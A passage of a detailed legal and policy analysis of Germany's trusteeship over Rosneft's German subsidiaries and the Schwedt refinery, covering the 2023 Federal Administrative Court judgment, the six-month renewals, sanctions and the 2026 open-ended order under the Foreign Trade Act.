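Four companies filed the claim: the two shareholders, based in Luxembourg and Moscow, and the two German companies whose votes the ministry had transferred. The German companies dropped out on 15 February, a week before the first hearing (paragraph 6). The judgment gives no reason, but the Federal Network Agency could instruct their managers and had no interest in letting them challenge its appointment. It is less clear how they came to join the claim in October, when the agency already controlled them.

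The government argued that the remaining claimants could not sue because the Russian state controlled them. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed. The limited company act gives shareholders their votes, section 17 sets the conditions for taking those votes away, and neither law treats foreign or state owners differently (paragraph 17). Such owners can therefore ask a court to check whether the ministry kept to the statute. It is harder for Rosneft to argue that they can also rely on the German constitution.

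The shareholders asked the court to annul the order, make the government disclose everything the trustee had done, and reverse all of it (paragraph 7). The court rejected the request for information as inadmissible, because the judges would have investigated the trustee's actions themselves if they had needed to decide what to reverse (paragraph 114). They found the order lawful, so there was nothing to reverse, and the shareholders did not get a full account from the court case of how the trustee had run their companies.

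### The missing hearing

German authorities must normally let those affected comment before issuing an order against them. Rosneft complained that the ministry had not done this. The government replied that it had been in constant contact with the companies and that the matter was in any case too urgent for a formal hearing.

The court accepted only the second answer. Talks count as a hearing if the authority makes clear what order it intends to issue and why it wants comments, but the ministry's talks had been too vague to qualify. They had also involved only people from Rosneft Deutschland, not the shareholders who were about to lose their voting rights (paragraph 20).

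An authority may skip the hearing if even the shortest deadline for comments would very probably make its measure come too late. Courts apply this exception strictly, because hearings are a basic principle of fair procedure (paragraph 21). The ministry had received reports that the owners wanted to withdraw large sums. The court thought it could assume that Rosneft would use even a few days' notice to order ruinous payments and threaten to interrupt deliveries (paragraph 22). EU restrictions on payments did not remove the danger, because the ministry also had signs that people were trying to arrange deals to get around them.

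The court's reasoning depends mainly on secrecy, although its definition of urgency refers to lost time. There was arguably time for a short hearing, since the first reports arrived in mid-August and the order took effect a month later, but a hearing would have warned Rosneft.

Rosneft also had little chance to learn at the time the true reason why there had been no hearing. In the published order, the ministry referred only briefly to the public interest, and its detailed argument was in an internal memo of 1 September. The court considered the brief reference sufficient because the rest of the order showed which public interests the ministry meant (paragraph 25).

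### Who operates a refinery

Section 17 applies only to companies that operate critical infrastructure, either themselves or through affiliates. Rosneft argued that its two German companies did neither. The argument had some basis, because PCK Raffinerie GmbH runs the Schwedt plant day to day. The two Rosneft companies only hold stakes in PCK, and RN Refining & Marketing holds its stake indirectly.

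The Bundesverwaltungsgericht defined an operator as anyone with a decisive influence on the nature or running of all or part of an installation, taking legal, factual and economic circumstances into account (paragraph 42). Several companies can therefore count as operators of the same refinery. German pollution law allows only one operator for each plant that needs a permit, but the court refused to adopt that rule. Section 17 exists to keep plants running, so the judges wanted the ministry to be able to act against anyone who could endanger a plant's contribution to the energy supply (paragraph 43).

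The judges then found that the consortium agreement among Schwedt's owners gave each of them a decisive influence, both through a veto over many decisions, however small the owner's stake, and through the right to carry out a large expansion alone (paragraph 44).

Rosneft replied that RN Refining & Marketing had leased its refining capacity to Rosneft Deutschland. The court found that the draft contract Rosneft submitted did not help its case, because RN Refining & Marketing kept its rights as a shareholder (paragraph 45). The court also found it irrelevant that only Rosneft Deutschland had registered as an operator with the Federal Office for Information Security (paragraph 46).

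On this definition, a company that can block decisions can be an operator, even if it cannot make any on its own. This also applies to Schwedt's other owners, although the ministry could take their votes only if it also showed that they were likely to fail in their part of the supply. The ministry did not know the full extent of these vetoes when it issued the order (paragraph 95), but whether a company operates a refinery depends on its actual rights.

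### How likely the harm must be

Rosneft denied that there was any concrete danger. It said the trouble with banks and suppliers was limited to individual cases, that both companies had done their work until the day of the order, and that they had not refused to switch to other oil. It also argued that section 17 was too vague.

The court answered the last point by noting that most of the section's terms come from the law on preventing danger, so earlier judgments help to define them. It added that Parliament could not have been much more precise, because threats to the energy supply can arise in so many ways (paragraphs 32 to 34).

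The Bundesverwaltungsgericht interpreted a company's "tasks" in Section 17 broadly. A company's task is to keep making the contribution to the energy supply that it has made so far, even if no law obliges it to (paragraph 48). This includes preparing in good time for foreseeable market changes (paragraph 49). A company fails in this task if its contribution falls considerably, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone is to blame (paragraph 50).

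Under the central test, in paragraph 51, the ministry needs evidence from which a reasonable official could conclude that the contribution will probably fall if nobody intervenes. The graver the harm, the less likely it has to be. For example, the ministry might have to wait and see if there were a one-in-ten chance of a brief shortage of bitumen for roads, but it might not have to wait if there were the same chance of a whole region losing its heating in winter. The court itself gave no percentages. It said that a low probability is enough for threats to the energy supply, because the supply is so important to the public, but that a bare possibility is not.

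This leaves the ministry considerable discretion when the stakes are high, because the judgment does not specify how probable the harm must be. The scale would also matter if such a test were applied to an AI developer, because people disagree widely about how likely and how severe the harm from advanced AI might be.

The court assessed the danger by what the ministry knew or could have known in mid-September 2022 (paragraphs 28 and 52), so the fact that Russian oil was still reaching Schwedt in November did not help Rosneft's case.

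On those facts the judges found two dangers. The first was an interruption of deliveries through the Druzhba pipeline, which seemed likely after that summer's failures on Nord Stream 1 and Druzhba's southern branch. Rosneft's lawyers conceded in a brief that an interruption had a certain probability (paragraph 54). Its German subsidiaries had not prepared for one (paragraphs 58 to 60), although the court in effect expected them to protect themselves against their own parent company.

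The second danger was overcompliance, especially by banks and insurers. The court treated it as a sufficient reason by itself, so Rosneft would have had to refute both dangers (paragraph 61). The judges therefore left open a third issue, whether Rosneft Deutschland's computer systems had been secure enough (paragraph 66).

The managers had thought these problems manageable. The court attributed their optimism to the risks they had become used to taking to keep the companies going, and did not accuse them of lying (paragraph 63).

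Finally, the ministry had to show that the companies' failure would threaten the security of supply. The court considered how large an area and how many people a shortage would affect, and how long it would be likely to last. Without the Rosneft companies' contribution, Schwedt would have fallen below the minimum load it needs to operate, and the north-east would have faced serious and lasting shortages (paragraph 69).

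### Limiting property and taking it

Rosneft argued that section 17 allowed disguised expropriation and that the ministry should at least have decided in principle whether the owners would receive compensation.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht understands expropriation as the state taking away all or part of a property right to carry out a public task. Because section 17 leaves the owner its shares, the court held that the provision only limits what owners may do with their property (paragraph 36). Such limits require an immediate decision on compensation only if they would otherwise be unreasonable, and the court considered it reasonable for an owner to be unable to vote its shares for six months (paragraph 37).

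Less obviously, the same paragraph also requires the ministry's orders to be proportionate and reasonable when they are directed against owners whom the constitution's property guarantee protects. The ministry may not issue an order that would place an unreasonable burden on such an owner, even if it promises compensation later. It is unclear how this fits with the act's compensation clause, which covers effects beyond what owners must ordinarily accept. The clause may now apply mainly to effects that nobody could foresee when the ministry issued the order.

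Rosneft may not have been able to rely on the property guarantee. The Moscow shareholder could not, because constitutional rights of this kind do not extend to companies based outside the EU (paragraph 90). The Luxembourg shareholder was based in the EU, but states held most of its ultimate parent, Rosneft Oil Company. A Russian state company owned 40.4 per cent, Rosneft's own subsidiaries another 10.36 per cent, and Qatar's investment company 18.46 per cent (paragraph 92). The court doubted that a company in which private shareholders are a minority serves the private freedom that these rights protect. It did not decide the question, because the order would have been lawful even if the Luxembourg company had constitutional rights.

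One important precedent favours companies owned by foreign states. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) in Karlsruhe let a German subsidiary of the Swedish state company Vattenfall invoke the property guarantee against a nuclear law. *Parlamentarisches Fragerecht bei Treuhandverwaltung* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), explains that this exception is narrow, because Vattenfall belonged to an EU member state and the court thought it had no other legal remedy. Some legal scholars doubt the second point, arguing that Vattenfall could have asked an ordinary court for a declaration of its rights. Rosneft did have another remedy, which it was using in Leipzig.

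The Leipzig judges also considered whether the order discriminated against a Russian owner. They said the ministry had acted because of the danger to supply, not because of where the shareholders were based or which state controlled them. They added that German companies with full constitutional protection would have to accept the same treatment in the same situation (paragraph 103).

This is true of the legal test but less so of the facts. Banks and insurers avoided the companies because Rosneft controlled them, so the owner's nationality helped create the danger that justified the order. Still, the court's answer means that the ministry could use section 17 against owners who are neither foreign nor hostile, such as a German family whose refinery was about to fail, if the energy supply depended on it.

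### Why milder measures were not enough

When the German state restricts rights, it must choose the mildest measure that works equally well. Rosneft considered the trusteeship disproportionate. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) examined several alternatives to it.

The court agreed with the ministry that a second letter of comfort would have been less effective (paragraph 97), as would a trusteeship over individual refinery stakes or over PCK Raffinerie GmbH (paragraph 98). According to the press release on the judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), the ministry did not have to rely on the oil reserves to cover a shortage it could see coming, because the reserves exist for unforeseen shortages.

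One alternative was to leave the owners in charge and order the companies to expand the pipeline from Rostock and sign contracts for other oil. The court said that no statute allowed the ministry to do this, and that it would also have worked less well. The ministry would have had to issue many separate orders and enforce each one, without knowing the business well enough to target them properly. The managers and the shareholders behind them could also have made other decisions that cancelled out the effect (paragraph 99).

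This is the best argument in the judgment for controlling a company's votes instead of issuing rules. An authority that gives orders from outside has to predict how the company might evade them, whereas a trustee sees the accounts and contracts, can change its instructions the next day, and can dismiss a manager who ignores them. The court considered the power to replace managers necessary for the same reason (paragraph 100).

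The court was less demanding about whether the trusteeship would work. A measure is suitable if it can help achieve its aim, even if success is uncertain (paragraph 93). The trustee could not finish the larger pipeline within the order's six months, but the engineering would take only about that long, so the trustee could at least make the preparations. If the other owners of Schwedt refused to pay, the trustee could, as a last resort, have Rosneft's companies finance the whole project (paragraph 95). That would have meant spending an estimated €400 million against the owner's wishes.

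### The accusation of a disguised embargo

Rosneft's most serious charge was that the ministry had used the trusteeship to impose an oil embargo that no law provided for. The German state can restrict imports only if a statute allows it. In December 2022, the trustee told Rosneft's two companies to stop buying Russian crude. Germany had promised to give up Russian pipeline oil, but neither Germany nor the EU had yet turned that promise into a binding ban.

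If that had been the plan from the start, the ministry would have misused its discretion. An authority may use a power only for the purpose Parliament intended, and Parliament wrote section 17 to protect the energy supply. To determine the ministry's purpose, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht started from the published reasons and compared them with the internal file. It considered later events only if they showed what officials had intended when they issued the order (paragraph 76).

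| Evidence the court examined | The court's reading | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| An email of 22 March 2022 containing the word "narrative" | An informal name for a first idea that did not prevail | 80 |
| Germany's declaration of late May on pipeline oil | Officials had considered a trusteeship since March, because of banks and suppliers | 80, 81 |
| A note of 5 August saying that a trustee could forbid purchases of Russian oil | A way to prepare the company for a legal ban that officials still expected | 81 |
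| Two letters from a state secretary in August | Requests to prepare for new rules and to fill the storage tanks, with no visible link to the trusteeship | 82 |
| Remarks by economics minister Robert Habeck in the spring | Made before the ministry had decided on a trusteeship | 86, 87 |
| The trustee's instruction of 15 December | Too late and too sudden to have been part of a plan made in September | 88 |

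The ministry's papers from March were the best evidence against Rosneft's charge. More than two months before Germany made its declaration, officials were already discussing a trusteeship as a way to rescue the companies from overcompliance. The June paper that recommended the order also named overcompliance as the current danger. The email about a "narrative" is harder to interpret, because someone in the ministry wrote it one day before Rosneft Deutschland asked for help. But the company did ask for help and warned of insolvency in its own letter, so officials did not have to invent the problem.

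The note of 5 August sounds more damaging. Its writer thought that Rosneft Deutschland could not keep both options open and had to decide at once, whatever the legal position in December. Because new supply contracts took months to arrange, the court understood the note to mean that the trustee should prepare for a law rather than replace one (paragraph 81).

Habeck's remarks proved little, because Section 17 was not yet in force and the government's plans were still very open when he made them (paragraph 87). He had said that Germany was negotiating with Poland about supplies for Schwedt in case Rosneft no longer operated the refinery. On 3 May he had also said that Germany would naturally harm itself.

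The published order also appeared to contradict the June paper. The order described extra oil through the Polish port of Gdansk as necessary, but the paper had called the small amount available there not decisive. The court did not see this as a sign that the reasons were invented, because the paper had argued only that Poland's refusal was no reason to prefer expropriation to a trusteeship, and had not denied that the refinery could use the oil (paragraph 78).

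The court found further support in the timing. The order came more than three months after the declaration on pipeline oil, and the immediate trigger was the warnings about cash (paragraph 83). This argument is weaker than it looks, because the chancellor had told the ministry to wait until the future of the Nord Stream 1 deliveries was clear, and a ministry that secretly wanted an embargo would have had to wait just as long. The warnings explain why the ministry acted in September, but they do not rule out another aim.

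Rosneft also objected that the ministry had never asked the companies whether the warnings were true. By then, according to the court, the ministry and the companies no longer trusted each other. The companies had been slow and selective in telling the ministry about their problems with partners and the parent's requests for money. Some of the relevant emails reached the court only after it had ordered the taking of evidence (paragraph 83).

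The witnesses gave Rosneft little help. Its two managing directors confirmed the facts behind the ministry's fears. They judged the risks differently, but neither testified that officials had acted for some other reason (paragraph 85). Even if the ministry had misjudged the risk, Rosneft would have needed evidence that officials knew this and used the danger as an excuse (paragraph 84).

That left the instruction of 15 December. The court thought a ministry with a settled plan would hardly have let the trustee wait until two weeks before the deadline, because the delay made it harder to change suppliers. The court found it more likely that in September nobody had decided how to end Russian imports (paragraph 88).

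The conclusion has good support. The danger from banks and insurers was real, Rosneft's own managers described it, and officials had been working on it since March. But two features of the case made a pretext very difficult to prove. First, the lawful aim and the alleged secret aim called for many of the same steps. The order openly sought to make Schwedt less dependent on Russian oil, even against the owners' commercial interests (paragraph 74), so a note about buying oil elsewhere is consistent with either aim.

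The second is that the court was reviewing the September order and used the December instruction only as a clue to what the ministry had intended three months earlier. It never decided whether a state trustee may tell a company to give up lawful imports when no statute bans them. A private shareholder may do so for any reason, but the court did not directly address whether an agency bound by the constitution has the same freedom when it votes someone else's shares.

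### The 1989 treaty and the problem of renewals

Rosneft also relied on the investment treaty that West Germany signed with the Soviet Union in June 1989. It protects investors from each country against expropriation by the other and against measures with a similar effect. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht confirmed that the treaty still applies between Germany and Russia, but found that the Moscow company could invoke it only for RN Refining & Marketing. The treaty did not cover the shares in Rosneft Deutschland, because they belonged to the Luxembourg company. That company gave Rosneft a possible claim to German constitutional rights, but it is based in neither treaty state (paragraph 108).

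Under the treaty, a measure can amount to expropriation even if the owner keeps its title. According to paragraph 109, this happens only if the state deprives the owner of its essential powers more than temporarily and leaves it with little more than nominal ownership. Six months without voting rights did not meet this test, given the rights that section 17 leaves the owner. Rosneft had trouble getting profits out of Germany, but the court attributed this to EU sanctions that predated the trusteeship.

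The court thought the treaty still protected the owner even though the ministry could keep renewing the six-month order indefinitely. The owner can challenge each renewal as a new measure, and a court must then consider the whole period since the first order. If control has lasted long enough, the latest renewal can amount to expropriation even though it adds only six months.

The judges did not say how long that would take. The passage is still the clearest limit in the judgment, because the court relied on the same short period to justify restricting business freedom (paragraphs 35 and 101), to distinguish the trusteeship from expropriation under the constitution (paragraph 36), and to find the burden on the shareholders proportionate (paragraph 102). Paragraph 102 refers expressly to a first order limited to six months. The government could cite the judgment with much less confidence after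 several years of control. Rosneft has since challenged the order of February 2026 in the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg, according to osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*.

### The Constitutional Court and the open questions

After a final judgment by the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) in Leipzig, the losing side can still file a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which examines only whether the authorities or the lower court violated constitutional rights. The Constitutional Court received a complaint against the Rosneft judgment in 2023, and a three-judge chamber decided it on 20 November 2024 (file number 1 BvR 2268/23). The case history published with the Federal Administrative Court's judgment lists this decision but not its outcome or reasons.

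A chamber made the decision, so Section 17 survived, because only a full senate of the Constitutional Court can strike down an act of Parliament. A chamber can uphold a complaint only if it is clearly justified under principles that the court has already settled. Far more often, it declines to accept the complaint, and it can do so without giving reasons.

The complaint probably failed. In June 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages still cited the Leipzig judgment as an authority on companies controlled by foreign states, and they are unlikely to have done so without comment if the Constitutional Court had overturned it. Russian state control also made it hard for Rosneft to bring most complaints about property or business freedom. But the Constitutional Court could refuse to accept a complaint without agreeing with the Leipzig court's reasoning, so a refusal would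 add little to the judgment's authority.

Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023), a legal commentary published two days after the Leipzig judgment, accepted that the judgment might have settled everything from an administrative court's point of view, but saw many open questions in constitutional, European and international law. The judgment supports this view. Besides the Luxembourg company's constitutional rights, the judges left open whether the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applied at all (paragraph 107) and whether international law allows Germany to exclude most foreign owners from compensation (paragraph 38).

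The judges had good reason to leave these questions open, because the answers would not have changed the result. For example, if the exclusion from compensation were unlawful, only the exclusion would be invalid, and the ministry could still order trusteeships. But the questions would matter more to a private owner from another EU country, whose constitutional rights would be much harder to dispute.

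Section 17(6) lets the court preserve the trustee's decisions even if the order behind them was unlawful. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht also left open whether this power is compatible with higher law, because Rosneft had lost and the court did not have to decide the point (paragraph 115). An owner that wins will therefore have to argue it from the beginning, possibly after the trustee has replaced the managers and signed new contracts.

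## 2023 to 2026: from six-month renewals to control without an end date

The first order over the two Rosneft companies was due to end on 15 March 2023. The economics ministry renewed it that day and five more times after that, extending it to 10 March 2026. Shortly before that date, the ministry replaced the order with one that has no end date.

Parliament had meant trusteeships to be temporary, but the government could not find an acceptable way to end this one. Returning the voting rights to Rosneft would probably have driven banks and suppliers away again. Rosneft promised to sell the companies but did not, and the government was unwilling to expropriate them.

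### Six renewals and a changed reason

The first renewal ran to 10 September 2023. The other five together covered the thirty months to 10 March 2026, so each must have lasted the full six months that section 17 of the Energy Security Act allows.

The companies stopped buying Russian crude at the start of 2023, so Russia could no longer harm them by withholding it. This removed one of the two dangers behind the original order. The ministry therefore based the first renewal on its expectation that business partners would withdraw if the trusteeship ended. The companies would then be unable to buy oil from enough different sources. They would also lose service firms and suppliers of refinery materials, and customers might run short of fuel.

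The ministry signed the sixth renewal on 3 September 2025 for similar but more specific reasons. According to *Germany*, a later analysis by OSW, many contracts allowed the other party to terminate if Rosneft regained control.

What would happen without a trustee is relevant under Section 17, so this was a legitimate argument. But this kind of danger does not lessen with time. Partners had come back because Rosneft no longer controlled the companies, and a trusteeship cannot change who owns the shares. The termination clauses may even have made the trusteeship harder to end, since the companies presumably signed some of those contracts under the trustee.

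### The lawsuit over the first renewal

On 17 April 2023, a month after losing their case against the original order, Rosneft's Luxembourg and Moscow companies sued over the first renewal. The Federal Administrative Court asked for the ministry's complete file the same day. The ministry sent it in instalments until November but withheld parts as confidential.

The argument was mainly about two consultants' reports. One, dated 29 September 2022, examined whether rail tank wagons could make up for lower output at the refineries in Schwedt and Leuna. The ministry had blacked out the capacities and quantities throughout. The other, from April 2023, covered Schwedt's role in security of supply, including the port, oil store and pipeline at Rostock.

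On 14 December 2023 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (BVerwG), in *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen; Verlängerung der Treuhandverwaltung* (2023), ordered the ministry to submit the first report without redactions, along with certain pages of the second (file number 8 A 2.23). The court said the conditions for a trusteeship would probably not be met if other sources could easily replace Schwedt's contribution (paragraph 13). In that case, north-eastern Germany would have enough fuel and heating even if the two Rosneft companies collapsed without a trustee.

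In the first case, the judges had found that Schwedt was not replaceable. By March 2023 the refinery was already working without Russian crude, so they would not simply carry that finding over, though they did not say that Schwedt was now replaceable. They also rejected asking an expert instead, because only what the ministry knew at the time counts, and that was in the report it had redacted (paragraph 16).

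The order decided only that the documents were relevant to the case. If the ministry still refused to hand them over, a special panel of the court could decide in private whether the ministry was entitled to keep them secret.

The government had also argued that the lawsuit was pointless because the first renewal had expired in September. The court rejected this argument (paragraph 7), reasoning that the renewal was probably still the legal basis for decisions the trustee had taken under it. Even if it was not, Rosneft had a sufficient interest in a ruling because it had put a figure on its alleged losses and announced that it would claim compensation. This matters for any owner under a six-month order, because the order will often expire before a court can decide.

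The court does not appear to have published a judgment in the case. In May 2026, the Russian news agency Prime's article *"Роснефть" подала новый иск против ФРГ из-за управления активами ее "дочек"* (2026) listed the lawsuit among Rosneft's earlier legal steps without reporting a result. The agency also said that Rosneft's lawyers had demanded damages from the ministry, but did not give the amount.

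### Rosneft's promise to sell

A sale would have been the easiest solution for Germany. A new owner could have brought back the banks, and the state would have owed no compensation. But only Rosneft could sell the shares.

Rosneft agreed on paper to sell. By September 2025 it had reached four agreements on a sale with the German government, the latest with a deadline of 28 February 2026. Media reports in 2024 named the Qatar Investment Authority and Kazakhstan's state oil company KazMunayGas as possible buyers. OSW saw no progress in 2025 and reported that the Qataris were believed to have pulled out.

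OSW concluded that Rosneft was only pretending to negotiate. This is plausible, because as long as a sale seemed possible, the government had a reason not to expropriate. But Rosneft may also have disliked the price, since any buyer would expect a large discount on a refinery business whose owner cannot vote its shares and whose main plant is short of crude.

### American sanctions

On 22 October 2025 the United States put Rosneft and its competitor Lukoil on its main sanctions list, which freezes a company's assets and bars Americans from dealing with it, as WorldECR (2025) reported. Rosneft still owned its German subsidiaries, so the sanctions covered them too. Transferring the voting rights to a German agency had reassured many European banks, but American sanctions generally depend on who owns a company.

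A week later the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued a general licence, which allowed anyone to do business with the two German companies until 29 April 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Washington had considered making such a licence non-renewable, to give Berlin six months to settle who owned the companies. Britain had also sanctioned Rosneft, but the British licence for the German companies runs until 22 October 2027, according to Interfax (2025).

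Germany changed the legal basis of the trusteeship without settling the ownership question. On 5 March 2026, five days after the new order took effect, the United States replaced its licence with OFAC's *General License No. 129A* (2026), which has no expiry date.

It is unclear how much the new order contributed to the longer licence. dts Nachrichtenagentur reported in *USA nehmen Rosneft Deutschland von Sanktionen aus* that the order made it possible, but also pointed to the conflict in the Middle East and its effect on energy markets. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had met President Trump in Washington that week, and Brandenburg's premier thanked Merz for raising the matter directly, according to dpa's *Raffinerie PCK bleibt von US-Ölsanktionen befreit*. Krämer (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung begrüßt Planungssicherheit für PCK Schwedt* that Washington had also promised in writing the previous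 October to exempt the German business.

The licence makes it easier to run the German companies, but it does not cover dealings with Rosneft's other sanctioned companies, including the German companies' shareholders. A buyer who needed an American bank to pay those shareholders would therefore need separate permission. OFAC can also withdraw the licence.

### The European ban

The EU had already banned its companies and citizens from doing business with certain Russian state-controlled firms. The Ost-Ausschuss der Deutschen Wirtschaft reported that EU members agreed on an 18th package of sanctions against Russia on the night of 17 to 18 July 2025, after a long blockade by Slovakia. According to the German economics ministry, European subsidiaries of sanctioned Russian companies would now also fall under EU sanctions unless a public trustee controlled them.

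The law professor Till Patrik Holterhus told a Bundestag committee that the ban does not apply to a company that a member state has put under trusteeship, or for which a custodian exercises the shareholder's rights (*Wortprotokoll der 20. Sitzung*, 2025).

This changed the purpose of the trusteeship, which had begun as a way to reassure banks about lawful business. Under the new rules, the business itself would be illegal without a trustee. Bundesnetzagentur warned in its March 2026 letter to business partners, *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*, that without an exception the companies could no longer do any business.

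| Sanctions | What exempts the German companies | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| United States | General License 129A | No date set |
| United Kingdom | A general licence | 22 October 2027 |
| European Union | The trusteeship | When the trusteeship ends |

The letter gives the exception as the reason for the new order, but that explains only part of the decision, since the companies were already under trusteeship. The government also wanted to end the short deadlines. Reuters' *Berlin puts Rosneft units into trusteeship* (2026) reports that the six-monthly renewals had created uncertainty, above all about the Schwedt refinery. A ministry spokesperson had also said that Germany wanted to stop having to ask Washington for an exemption every six months, as Bloomberg reported in Rigzone's *Germany to Tweak Rosneft Trusteeship to Avert Sanctions*.

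### Section 6a of the Foreign Trade Act

Parliament created the new power quickly, as it had in 2022. The coalition of CDU/CSU and Social Democrats added it to a bill mainly about criminal penalties for breaking sanctions. The committee held a hearing on 17 December 2025 and finished its report on 14 January 2026. In committee, the coalition voted for the amended bill, the AfD voted against it, and the Greens and the Left abstained. The Bundestag passed the bill on 15 January, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026).

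The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) contains the text of Section 6a, which applies to German companies that fall under the EU ban. The company or one of its affiliates must also be in a business that Germany treats as sensitive when it screens foreign investors, such as critical infrastructure. A trusteeship is allowed only if, without it, one of the interests that the Foreign Trade Act protects would be in concrete danger. The Federal Network Agency gives the example of essential needs going unmet in all or part of Germany.

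Although everyone was thinking of Rosneft, the committee's cost estimate assumed that 15 companies would be affected.

| | Section 17, Energy Security Act | Section 6a, Foreign Trade Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Operators of critical energy infrastructure, including through affiliates | German companies under the EU ban with a link to a sensitive business |
| Danger | The company fails in its part of the energy supply, which threatens supply as a whole | Harm to an interest such as public security |
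| Duration | Six months, with any number of renewals | No fixed end, with a review every six months |
| Trustee's task | Keep the business running in line with its importance for energy supply | None stated |
| First court | Federal Administrative Court | Higher administrative court |

Much else is the same, including the ban on transferring the shares, the rules on costs and compensation, and the rule that the order takes effect immediately even if it is challenged in court.

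The change from renewals to reviews matters because it reversed what happens if officials do nothing. Under section 17, the trusteeship ended unless the ministry published a new order with new reasons. It now continues under section 6a, and the owner stays without voting rights, unless the ministry finds that the conditions no longer apply.

The owner also loses a regular opportunity to go to court. The Leipzig judges had relied on the owner's right to challenge each renewal, but a six-monthly review need not produce an order the owner can challenge. Rosneft could presumably ask the ministry to lift the trusteeship and sue if it refused, but section 6a sets out no such procedure.

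Holterhus, the Greens' nominee, said at the hearing that the two provisions differed fairly significantly, especially under constitutional law. One obvious difference is the six-month limit, which was very important to the Leipzig judgment.

Section 6a also lacks the powers for forced changes of capital and sales of company assets that Parliament had added to the Energy Security Act. If the ministry wanted to bring new money into the Rosneft companies as it did at SEFE, it might have to return to that act.

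The same law also created a milder alternative. If the EU ban prevents a shareholder from voting and this paralyses the company, the company can ask its local court to appoint a custodian for the shares. The custodian is independent, takes no instructions and may not sell the shares. This would suit a firm that has a Russian shareholder but does not need the state to run it. At Schwedt, the government would have given up a lot of control, because it could not have told a custodian where the companies should buy their oil.

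### The order of 27 February 2026

About a week before the new order, the European Commission allowed Germany to take permanent control of Rosneft Deutschland because it saw no competition problem, according to Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*. EU merger rules apply to lasting changes of control, and it was easier to argue that an order expiring after six months was not a lasting change.

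The ministry issued the order on 27 February and published it on 28 February, Rosneft's deadline to sell under its agreement with the government. The sixth renewal would have expired ten days later. Little changed for the companies' staff. The Federal Network Agency is still the trustee and has the same powers.

The order has no end date, so nobody has to renew it, but it lapses automatically if the EU repeals the ban on which it depends. Rosneft would then regain its voting rights. This could happen after a peace agreement, while banks and insurers might still be unwilling to deal with Rosneft. The ministry could try to use section 17 again, but it would have to prove the danger to the energy supply from scratch.

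Germany can influence this decision in Brussels but cannot make it alone. In October 2026, after Trump and Vladimir Putin made an agreement on diesel, the German government stressed that it fully supported the sanctions, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung zu Trumps Diesel-Deal* (2026).

### Rosneft's paused lawsuit

Rosneft sued over the new order on 30 March 2026 at the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg. It filed only to meet the deadline and gave no legal reasons at first, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Rosneft verklagt Bundesregierung wegen PCK-Raffinerie*.

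The two sides were soon discussing whether to pause the case. In May, dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bund verhandelt mit Rosneft über Aussetzen von Klage* reported that the government had confirmed the talks in reply to a question from Michael Kellner, a Green member of the Bundestag. The two sides had not yet agreed. In October the government told the Bundestag that the case had been paused, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

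The government does not seem to have explained why. A German court can put a case on hold when both sides ask for it, so both presumably saw an advantage. Rosneft can keep its claim pending without having to argue it, and could resume the case if talks on a sale or on sanctions fail. The government avoids a ruling on section 6a while the companies' exemption from the EU ban depends on that section. If the court struck down the order, the companies might lose both their trustee and their right to do business.

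The pause also leaves open the hardest question, whether the control has lasted so long that it has become an expropriation. By October 2026, Rosneft had been without its voting rights for four years.

Neither statute specifies whether the one-month period for an owner to apply for compensation starts when one trusteeship directly replaces another. If it does, Rosneft's deadline to claim under the Energy Security Act passed in the spring of 2026.

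### Should Germany have expropriated Rosneft early?

Kellner, a state secretary in the economics ministry during the first years of the trusteeship, said in July 2026 that, in hindsight, Germany should have expropriated Rosneft straight away. The interview, MOZ's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt*, also covered why he had failed to achieve this in the previous coalition. He considers the trusteeship without an end date legally very risky and expropriation a safer way to keep the refinery and its jobs.

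According to OSW, the government waited partly because it feared that Russia would retaliate against German companies still operating there, or find a pretext to stop the Kazakh oil that reaches Schwedt through Russian pipelines. It was also short of money and worried about compensation claims worth billions. American attempts to bring Russia into talks about the war may have made it more cautious.

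The Kazakh oil is the best evidence that waiting helped. Schwedt received 1.5 million tonnes of it in 2024 and expected 2 million in 2025, about a fifth of what the refinery had produced in 2021. The oil helped Schwedt raise its capacity use from just under 70 per cent to just over 80.

But on 1 May 2026 Russia closed the Druzhba pipeline to Kazakh oil, even though Germany had expropriated nothing. Kellner accused Russia of trying to ruin the refinery. The closure came two months after the open-ended control order and may have been retaliation, though the timing alone does not prove it. The ministry tried to bring in more oil through Poland, at first without success. In July a Polish fuel trader announced a cargo from South America, as dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026) reported, and the ministry said the replacement deliveries had made Schwedt's supply more secure. Avoiding expropriation had gained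 Germany more than three years, but Russia could still close the pipeline.

The fear of compensation claims is harder to assess because it is still unclear whether Rosneft could claim anything under German law. Even so, a long lawsuit over the value of three refinery stakes was a real risk.

Kellner's case is strongest on investment. Even at just over 80 per cent of capacity, Schwedt barely broke even, and its works council said it was losing money. In July 2026 the local newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung reported in *PCK in Schwedt* that many investors were interested in the refinery's industrial park but that people saw the trusteeship as an obstacle. Someone planning a plant that will run for twenty years wants to know who will own the site, and until February 2026 the trustee could not be sure of its own role more than six months ahead. Before the law passed, Kellner had doubted that the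 new trusteeship would make investment any easier.

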